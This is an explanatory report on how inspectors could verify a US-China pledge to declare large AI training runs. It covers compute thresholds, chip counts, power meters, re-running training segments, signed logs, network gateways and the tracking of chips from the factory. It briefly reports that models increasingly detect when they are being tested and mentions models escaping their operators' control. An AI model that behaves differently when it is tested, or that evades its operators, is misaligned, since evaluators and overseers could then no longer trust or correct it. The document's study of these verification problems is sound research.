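In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, often every few seconds, so developers put them in one place and connect them with very fast cables. Newer methods need far less communication. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

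Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1 on three continents in 2024. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of the threshold in the example. In 2025 the company followed it with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it improved through reinforcement learning on scattered machines. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because most of the machines only generate attempts at tasks and send them back. These projects show that the methods work at a modest scale, but a run of 10^26 FLOP might lose much of its efficiency when spread over many sites.

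Network connections between sites may not be much of an obstacle for a state. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a 25-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in just over five minutes. If the sites exchanged updates every few hours, they would spend little time waiting for data. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could in principle complete a 10^26-operation run in about 290 days, plus any time lost to the inefficiency of training across sites, and each would look like a small data centre.

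Scher and colleagues anticipate this by defining a cluster as chips that share a building, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same task. They also cap the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes. Each DiLoCo site must hold a full copy of the model, and common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so the cap would limit such a site to models of around 80 billion parameters. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size if a memory limit is not enough, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks competent adversaries might disguise it.

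Developers can also improve a model's results without training it further. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better when given more compute for this. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and they link the faster progress to reasoning models. Developers also trained these models differently, so the finding does not isolate the effect of longer thinking. But a rival cannot learn from a declaration of training compute how much compute a state will devote to running the finished model. Barnett points out that running a model at a dangerous scale might also require large clusters, which an agreement could already be monitoring.

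### Ways to keep a pledge meaningful

The simplest response is to revise the threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China consented. Either government could therefore keep an outdated threshold in place. If the threshold instead fell automatically by a factor of three each year unless both states agreed otherwise, neither could block a reduction alone. This schedule would also increase the number of declarations and bring ever smaller sites into scope. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall.

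Counting chips avoids most arguments about definitions, because the count is the same whether the owner calls the work pre-training or fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues propose that each state register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Such a register gives only a loose upper bound on training compute. A state with 200,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 50% utilisation, enough for some thirty runs at the threshold. The register alone would not show whether the state had used the chips to train thirty large models or to answer customers' questions. For the states in the example, it would be most useful for checking whether the totals in their declarations of runs are plausible.

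A pledge could also refer directly to a model's abilities, for instance by requiring a declaration once the model passes a test of hacking skill. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits of this kind, but note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test reveals a dangerous skill, the developer already has the model and may have copied it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) adds that testers cannot yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A test can therefore show that a model has a skill, but not that it lacks one. This makes tests better as a follow-up to a compute declaration than as a replacement.

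The most drastic option is to slow algorithmic progress itself. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training outside monitored sites. Scher's June 2026 study examines how governments could verify such a ban and lists 28 possible measures, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies, and automated code reviews.

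Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to produce about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, and inspectors could check large monitored runs for unfamiliar techniques. He also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This scarcity would help inspectors less if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few experts who might talk.

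Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well a research ban could be verified. He also warns that governments could misuse the same measures for surveillance or to suppress legitimate science. Those risks might be worth accepting to enforce a halt in AI development, but they are hard to justify for the pledge in the example, which leaves both states free to train models of any size.

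### A poor measure of danger, but an early warning

Training compute was always a rough proxy for a model's capability, and better algorithms and longer reasoning at inference make it less reliable. A critic may reasonably ask why states should count it.

Daley accepts much of this criticism but defends compute as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished, whereas capability tests come later.

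*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives this defence some support. It found that advances among the most capable models came mainly from more training compute, whereas better techniques mattered most for models behind the frontier. A developer trying to build something that no rival has is therefore likely to need a conspicuously large training run, but one trying to reproduce an existing capability may not.

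How well the 10^26 threshold works therefore depends on what each state wants to be warned about. A state that mainly feared a rival's next major advance could keep the threshold, or even raise it as leading training runs grew. But if a state feared the spread of a particular dangerous capability, the threshold would have to fall every year, and it would eventually cover sites too small for inspectors to find.

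## Checking declared data centres

Suppose one of the two states in the running example declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s. It reports that, over the past 90 days, a single training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP occupied every chip for 77 days and the data centre answered customers' requests for the other 13. Inspectors from the other state arrive to check this.

Inspectors will learn very little by walking around a declared data centre, because chips training a secret model look the same as chips training a declared one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

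Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four subgoals, which they adapted from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA):

- 1A: The declared work took place as described.
- 1B: The declared work follows the rules.
- 2A: Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- 2B: No large data centre or collection of chips is missing from the declarations.

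If all four statements are true, no large breach can have happened. But a cheat needs to get past only one check, so the scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check. Statement 1B is easy to check under the example pledge, which sets no limit on training. Statement 2B requires a search beyond the declared sites. The difficult work for inspectors at this site is finding out whether the declared run is genuine (1A) and whether the chips did anything else (2A).

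### Counting and sealing

An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so the site should have about 12,500 servers. Inspectors can start by comparing the building with its plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear facilities, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors then choose chips at random from the operator's list and read their serial numbers, which manufacturers often burn into the chips. A matching number shows that the operator still has the chip.

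A state may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that the state could instead send the sampled chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This is practical because technicians can easily take out the servers that hold AI chips.

Any count starts going out of date when the inspectors leave. Seals on servers and doors show visibly if anyone has opened them. Cameras can record who moves equipment between visits, and inspectors can check the footage on site, without a live connection abroad. Inspectors also need seals and cameras to protect their own meters from tampering.

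These methods work on chips that are already installed. Nuclear inspectors have used them for decades, and data centres already have security cameras. Baker and colleagues nevertheless class cameras and checks of building plans as supplementary, because neither can achieve any of the four subgoals on its own. An accurate count of chips shows how much computing a site could have done, but not what computing it did.

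### Accounting for chip time

Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days. At 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use 2.9 million of them, or about a third. Inspectors at this site therefore have to make sure that no block of that size is unaccounted for, but they don't have to explain every hour of chip time.

Electricity meters on each server's supply show when its chips are running. It is harder to tell how much work the chips do in that time, since utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. They describe three ways to deal with this.

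One is to assume that the operator works efficiently, and to calculate how much chip time the declared work should have needed:

chip time explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × best plausible utilisation)

The declaration in the example implies utilisation of 30%, the bottom of the usual range. If the operator achieved 45%, the declared run took 51 days. In the remaining 26 days, the site could have trained a second model with another 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors who assume 45% would notice this gap, but they would also find it if the operator was honest but inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest giving technical help to operators who can't reach the expected efficiency, to reduce such false alarms.

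Power readings can narrow the range. If inspectors know how much energy the chips used and how many operations they perform per unit of energy, they can estimate the total. But that ratio depends on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving through memory, and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Developers also often repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results. The repeated work uses power without adding to the declared total.

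The last approach is to compare patterns in power use, which rises and falls during training as chips alternate between calculating and waiting for one another. Inspectors could run part of the declared work on similar chips, record the pattern, and look for it in the site's own power readings. An operator might be able to shorten a job while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how feasible this is.

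All three methods become less useful as sites grow. At a site with a million H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3% of the chip time in 90 days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the chip time. Baker and colleagues expect sensors to leave significant margins of error, and they list the modelling that would reduce those margins as an open research problem.

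The sensors are simple, and technicians can add them to existing equipment. Precise readings might need one sensor per chip, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Both governments have to trust the devices. The operator's government will worry that a foreign sensor could spy on the site or sabotage it, and the inspectors will worry that the operator has altered the sensor. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use a single open design, that either side may take apart random samples, and that the devices have no internet connection.

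### Network traffic and signed logs

Chips that train one model together exchange large amounts of data, which inspectors can also examine. Technicians can fit network taps, which copy the data on a cable, between servers. The traffic there is on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passes.

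The most revealing traffic passes between chips inside a server, at terabytes per second over proprietary connections. Tapping it would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Even with good samples of the traffic, nobody yet has a complete method for proving that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption is another obstacle, unless the operator gives the keys to a machine it supervises.

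Inspectors could avoid these problems if the chips recorded their own activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists hard-to-falsify audit trails and hardware attestation as verification methods. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require identified data centres to produce logs of how they used their machines, with attestation as a further step.

Attestation relies on a secret key inside the chip. A feature called secure boot prevents the chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software can then issue a certificate, signed with the key, stating, for instance, that the chip trained a certain model with certain code and data. To deter an operator from deleting incriminating certificates, the chip could count how many it has issued, so that inspectors would notice if any were missing. Inspectors could also add up the chip time on the certificates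 and compare it with the total from the meters.

Some installed chips, including Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, already have part of this technology. They support confidential computing, which protects data and programs from whoever runs the machine and lets an outsider confirm which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today, at limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on a model.

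A rival state is a much harder opponent than these features usually face, because it holds the chips and can take them apart. Shavit therefore combines signed logs with physical inspection of a random sample of chips, since most hardware attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. The features may also have flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

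Each government would also have to trust the chip's maker. Chinese inspectors might accept a log from an American site only if they believed that Nvidia had given Washington no way to falsify it, and American inspectors would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips. Shavit suggests that chip designers use security components with openly published designs, so that a rival can check them for backdoors, but he does not solve the wider problem of sabotage in the supply chain.

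### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct way to check that a training run took place is to repeat it, but that would take as much compute as the original, so researchers look for ways to check a small part. Shavit built on proof of learning, a technique invented to settle disputes over who had trained a model.

The operator keeps a transcript of the training run. This includes the program and its settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Before the inspection, the operator gives the inspectors a hash of the transcript, which is a short code computed from the file. In practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash, so the operator can't change the transcript afterwards without the inspectors noticing.

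The inspectors then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, they start from the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training steps with the recorded data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, because rounding differences between chips build up, so the inspectors accept any difference below an agreed tolerance.

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. Each random choice then has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a genuine segment. If inspectors re-run n segments, chosen independently, the chance that they find at least one false segment is:

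1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of segments that is false | 10 re-runs | 30 re-runs | 100 re-runs | 300 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The operator in the example might fabricate half of the declared run to free enough chip time for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Five re-runs would have a 97% chance of exposing the fabrication. At a site with a million chips, an operator would have to fabricate only about 3% of the work, and inspectors would need about 100 re-runs for a 95% chance of detecting it.

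The compute needed for re-runs depends on how long the segments are. If the transcript divides the declared run into 10,000 segments, re-running 100 of them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the original. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 58 days. With 100,000 segments, re-running 100 would take under six days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint might take up about 12 terabytes, so total storage would rise from 120 petabytes to 1.2 exabytes.

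The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every false segment they re-run, and it covers only some kinds of cheating. If an operator joined the records of two separate runs and presented them as one, the transcript might be false only at the join. With 10,000 segments, 100 random re-runs would have a 1% chance of including the false segment. Inspectors would need a test quick enough to apply to every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. Re-running would also miss the operator who claims 30% utilisation and achieves 45%, which only the check on chip time could reveal, because every segment of the declared run would be genuine.

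### Tying the transcript to the chips

A genuine transcript shows that the declared run happened, but it cannot rule out a second run on the same chips. Shavit's main addition was a way to link transcripts to particular chips.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of the parameters. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the portion to storage, and records a hash of it. The pauses come at random moments because an operator who knew the timing could load an innocent model just beforehand. Later, an inspector examines a random sample of chips and asks the operator for a transcript that explains each hash. The program, the data and the starting point determine the parameters almost exactly, and the parameters could take an astronomically large number of values. An operator who had trained a secret model would therefore struggle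 to find an innocent transcript that leads to the recorded portion.

The sampling works as before, except that inspectors now sample chips. Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP spread over a year at a site with 100,000 H100s. At full speed, it would use about 4% of the chips. If each chip records one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips involved would have a snapshot from any given month. About 3.8% of all chips would hold evidence of the run, so inspectors would need to sample 59 chips for a 90% chance of finding some. Because the run lasts all year, they could examine about five chips a month.

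Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold do not show a violation. Inspectors can compensate by designing their sampling for a threshold half as high.

Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. To catch training runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI later counted, the number of inspectors needed would roughly double. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut that number by a factor of ten.

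In 2023 this design was missing several parts. Many chips lacked the necessary security features, and nobody knew how to tell reliably whether a chip was training a model or doing something exempt, such as climate simulation. The larger problem was forgery. Researchers had already published ways to fool the original version of proof of learning, and a state would be a stronger opponent than a thief claiming someone else's model, because it would have the true transcript to work from and might be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training.

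### Progress since 2023

Researchers have since made forgery harder. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which Choi and others required the starting parameters and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that a cheat could not choose them to produce a desired result. They also tested whether each checkpoint had memorised the data the model had most recently seen, as genuine checkpoints do. These checks defeated the attacks the researchers tried, but the experiments were limited, and a new attack might succeed.

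This method is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. As developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning, the best-tested checks cover a smaller share of each run.

Small differences between honest runs are becoming less of a problem, at least for finished models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. If inspectors can expect an exact match, they no longer have to allow a tolerance for these differences, within which a cheat could hide changes.

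Engineers have also started building test systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. The account comes from the builders and gives no results. A rack holds only a few dozen chips, so success there would not show that the method works at a site with 100,000.

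### A data centre both sides trust

Re-running requires a computer that won't leak the operator's model and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The inspectors also need to know that nobody has rigged the computer to report a match. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, where the operator loads the transcript and the inspectors receive little more than a yes or no.

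The underlying idea, as Lawfare explains it, is that one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result and evidence that it used the right program and data.

For now, a physical cluster in a trusted building is the more practical way to provide this evidence, although mathematics alone could do so in principle. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's parameters or data. That is true of some computations, but Shavit found in 2023 that such proofs were far too inefficient for the largest training runs.

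Baker and colleagues divide control of the building between the two sides, so each is responsible for the risk that worries it most. The inspectors supply the chips, protect them from tampering and operate them. The operator's side controls the doors and all communication, and makes sure that only the agreed result leaves.

The check is harder if the declared run used chips that the inspectors do not trust. They would need chips of the same kind to reproduce the result closely, but those might contain a hidden flaw that makes false results look right. The operator could rewrite its program for trusted chips, and inspectors could compare the results of the two versions. Inspectors could also simulate the suspect chip in software, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which would limit this method to very small samples.

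Harack and colleagues combine a jointly trusted data centre with verification hardware in the declared sites that would only record evidence about the computations. The trusted data centre would check that evidence against the operator's declarations without exposing the underlying data. A device with one purpose is easier for two governments that distrust each other to examine than an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

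Such a system is one way to reach the verifiable rules on data centres that they expect after a few years of serious effort. They designed it for difficult conditions, assuming that developers can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that an agreement may have to cover sensitive military and intelligence uses of AI. Their estimate of a few years seems plausible for a system that works in most cases, but that period begins only once a serious effort is under way, and the research they call for is still at an early stage.

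This equipment would do little to verify the promise to report incidents. A meter that counts a chip's operations cannot show whether a model escaped its operators' control. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies as not verifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of effort.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Most of these schemes need at least one device that both governments trust, and such trust is hard to establish. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They propose a way to do without a jointly trusted processor.

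They suggest putting a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Data passes through it as follows:

1. A filter overwrites the parts of each data packet that carry no content but could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. A second unit computes a hash of the content and sends only that hash to the inspectors.
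3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for it.

Each side supplies some of the parts and watches the other's through optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light in two and run no software. The operator gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. The filter also uses random numbers, and anyone who chose them alone could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

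The sampling formula applies here too. If 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors who checked 3,200 random hashes would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handled.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving the building, on the reasoning that a secret model is of limited use if it has to stay there. It does not observe the chips and cannot stop the run itself. An operator could still do secret research inside and act on a very short message about the outcome. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to other methods, such as taps inside the data centre.

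At present the results could also leak through the site's ordinary output. A model's answers vary slightly for innocent reasons, and a cheat could hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second for a site with 200,000 chips all serving customers at full capacity. That is enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable calculations would prevent most of this leakage. The gateway also depends on guards, cameras and searches to stop people from carrying storage drives out of the site.

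Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be comparatively cheap. They estimate that the design would work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. So far they have only simulated it, at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built filters that work at the higher speed, but nobody has yet tested the whole gateway in hardware.

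### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues arrange the methods into six layers. Three are the security features of AI chips, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer in its full form could cover all four subgoals by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat.

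The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Developers have listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and a false declaration about a project of that size would probably require many contributors to stay silent. An interviewer could ask engineers at the site in the example whether the declared run took 77 days. These layers are weaker in countries where informants face severe punishment, and they will weaken everywhere if AI systems take over more of the engineers' work.

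The technical methods differ considerably in how close they are to use:

| Method | Works with installed chips? | Whom each side must trust | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, seals and cameras | Yes | The inspectors, and makers of seals and cameras | Inspectors' time | Decades of use in nuclear inspections |
| Power meters and other sensors | Yes | The sensors' makers, after joint vetting | One sensor per chip, server or rack | Meters are mature, but estimating FLOP from them is not |
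| Network taps | Between servers, but not between chips | The taps' makers, after joint vetting | Taps and machines to analyse samples | Pilot on one rack, no published results |
| Signed logs | Only chips with suitable security features | The chip's maker | Possibly new chips | Small pilots, and many flaws in similar products |
| Re-running segments | Yes | The operators of a shared cluster | Storage, and perhaps 1% of the original compute | Limited experiments, no proof against forgery |
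| Traffic fingerprinting | Yes, according to its designers | No single processor | A few months' engineering for a demonstration | Software simulation |

Shih and colleagues, whose study appeared on 24 November 2026, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Judging by their names, these seem to match the methods above roughly as follows: inspections and interviews are oversight, re-running and signed logs are proof, and sensors, taps and shared data centres are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary, acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and call for more research and testing with governments and industry. Their joint study is some evidence that experts in the two countries could agree on what to test.

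Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. They know of only modest funding for this work, such as $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices that would monitor AI chips from outside. They recommend building pilots, having expert teams attack them, and only then manufacturing devices in large numbers.

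The two states in the example could already count and seal the chips at declared sites, meter the sites' electricity and interview their staff. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run would take up about a third of the chip time over three months. These steps would make such cheating risky, though a patient operator who understated its efficiency might still succeed. The states could also agree to keep complete transcripts of every large training run from the first day. Inspectors may not be able to check the transcripts reliably for several years, but a government that falsified one today would risk its rival detecting the fraud later.

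## Finding undeclared data centres

Even if inspectors in the running example confirm every declaration at every declared site, they know nothing about a data centre that the other state left off its list, because they have no seals, meters or transcripts there. As Baker and colleagues point out, the scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest check. If inspectors would notice a hidden run at a declared site 99 times in 100 but would find a hidden site only 20 times in 100, the whole system works about 20% of the time, even with better meters at declared sites.

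Inspections of declared sites can miss undeclared activity, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly checked the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it, so that they can look for undeclared activities.

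In a July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of an AI agreement would fail first. They reasoned that monitors must control any collection of chips large enough to break the rules, which means preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and used public sources to estimate the size of site at which each measure stops working. Most proposals concentrate on chips already under monitoring and give less attention to finding hidden chips, the task most likely to fail as thresholds fall.

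States can look for undeclared compute by tracking chips from the factory or by searching for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but relying mainly on chip tracking. Few companies make the chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to spot, and developers may learn to split a training run among many small ones.

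### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which monitors record each AI chip when a factory makes it and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system. The system depends on only a few companies making advanced lithography machines, logic chips and high-bandwidth memory. Packaging, which joins the logic and the memory in one unit, is just as concentrated, and TSMC dominates the packaging method used for frontier AI chips.

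With several checkpoints, monitors can compare one company's figures with another's. According to Epoch AI, each Nvidia Blackwell chip contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers had delivered eight million stacks for Blackwell chips, enough for a million, and the packaging plant reported only 900,000 finished chips, monitors would ask what had happened to the memory for the other 100,000. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues adds a check later in the supply chain, comparing the manufacturers' sales records with what the chips' owners declare.

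Monitors must then make sure installed chips stay where they are. The counts, seals and cameras used at declared sites can do this now. Future chips might instead report their location by answering signed messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could send the answers from somewhere else, so this method needs better protection against tampering than existing chips may have.

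Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working if the compute threshold falls, because monitors follow each chip individually, whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in. Tracking would also make the search for undeclared data centres more manageable. If every new chip were registered, searchers would only have to find those sold before registration began.

The older chips would soon make up a minority of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, more than all AI chip makers together had sold by the end of 2025. A register that opened in January 2026 would have covered more than half of all compute within a year. But a state could still use the older chips to cheat, because 10,000 undeclared H100s train a model just as fast no matter how many new chips are shipped.

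### How exact the count must be

In the count cited earlier, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it placed only 15% in identified facilities. The 20.2 million is almost certainly a measure of computing power rather than a number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the totals, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. One of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

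It is also an estimate rather than a count. Epoch AI works mainly from chip makers' reported revenue, together with analysts' research and press reports. A chip enters the total when its maker delivers it, which may be months before a data centre switches it on. Epoch AI separately estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. If so, about a fifth of the total was in transit, in storage or awaiting installation.

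Most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner are not missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI groups together, and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says this last group includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But a hidden cluster could be larger, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and a well-known company could put some of its chips in an undeclared site at its government's request.

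A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 0.05% of the world's stock. To rule out such a site by accounting alone, monitors would need a margin of error smaller than that. Public estimates are far less accurate. In April 2026, Epoch AI staff found that they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, which would fill a hundred sites of that size. A treaty register with serial numbers should be far more accurate, since Epoch AI works without access to the companies' own records.

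The task is also harder for China than for the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, so the hidden site would be about 0.9% of their total. The five largest American owners held 71%, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the same site would be 0.07% of theirs. China's monitors would therefore have to be more than ten times as accurate as America's to rule out a hidden site of that size.

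Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this problem. At regular intervals, they compare the material that should be at a site with the material they can measure there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is rarely zero at a plant that handles plutonium in liquids and powders, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA's guidelines allow for an error of about 1% at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan announced that its plant at Tokai could not account for 206 kilograms, about 3% of the plutonium it had separated since 1977. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and to overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel contained, but 59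 kilograms remained unexplained.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because they are separate objects with serial numbers, more like sealed fuel rods. Complete records should therefore account for every chip, and monitors can investigate any that are missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's staff catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This does not prove where the other 50,000 went, but a gap that large gives investigators something specific to investigate.

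Broken chips complicate the count. If owners threw away 1% of the world's stock each year, the discarded chips would amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That many working chips would be enough for twenty hidden sites, and some of the chips reported as broken might still work. Inspectors would have to collect the discarded chips or watch them being destroyed.

Chips bought before monitoring begins are a bigger problem, because nobody kept a common register while companies were buying the first 20 million H100-equivalents. The IAEA faced a similar problem when South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after years of producing weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors had to reconstruct past production from the plants' operating records, with the government's cooperation. AI monitors could use invoices, customs records and data-centre logs in the same way, but a government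 with something to hide would have reason to leave those records incomplete.

### Chips made in China

Accounting works best when the chips are made in a third country, as most of Nvidia's are. But their manufacturer, TSMC, has its main factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so Chinese monitors might have to get their figures through a neutral body.

Monitors at ASML, TSMC and the three leading memory makers would miss an AI chip made entirely by Chinese suppliers. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, increasingly relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that uses an older kind of lithography machine instead of ASML's most advanced one. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, but its Chinese supplier, CXMT, is expanding. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that half of them will probably use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth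 memory.

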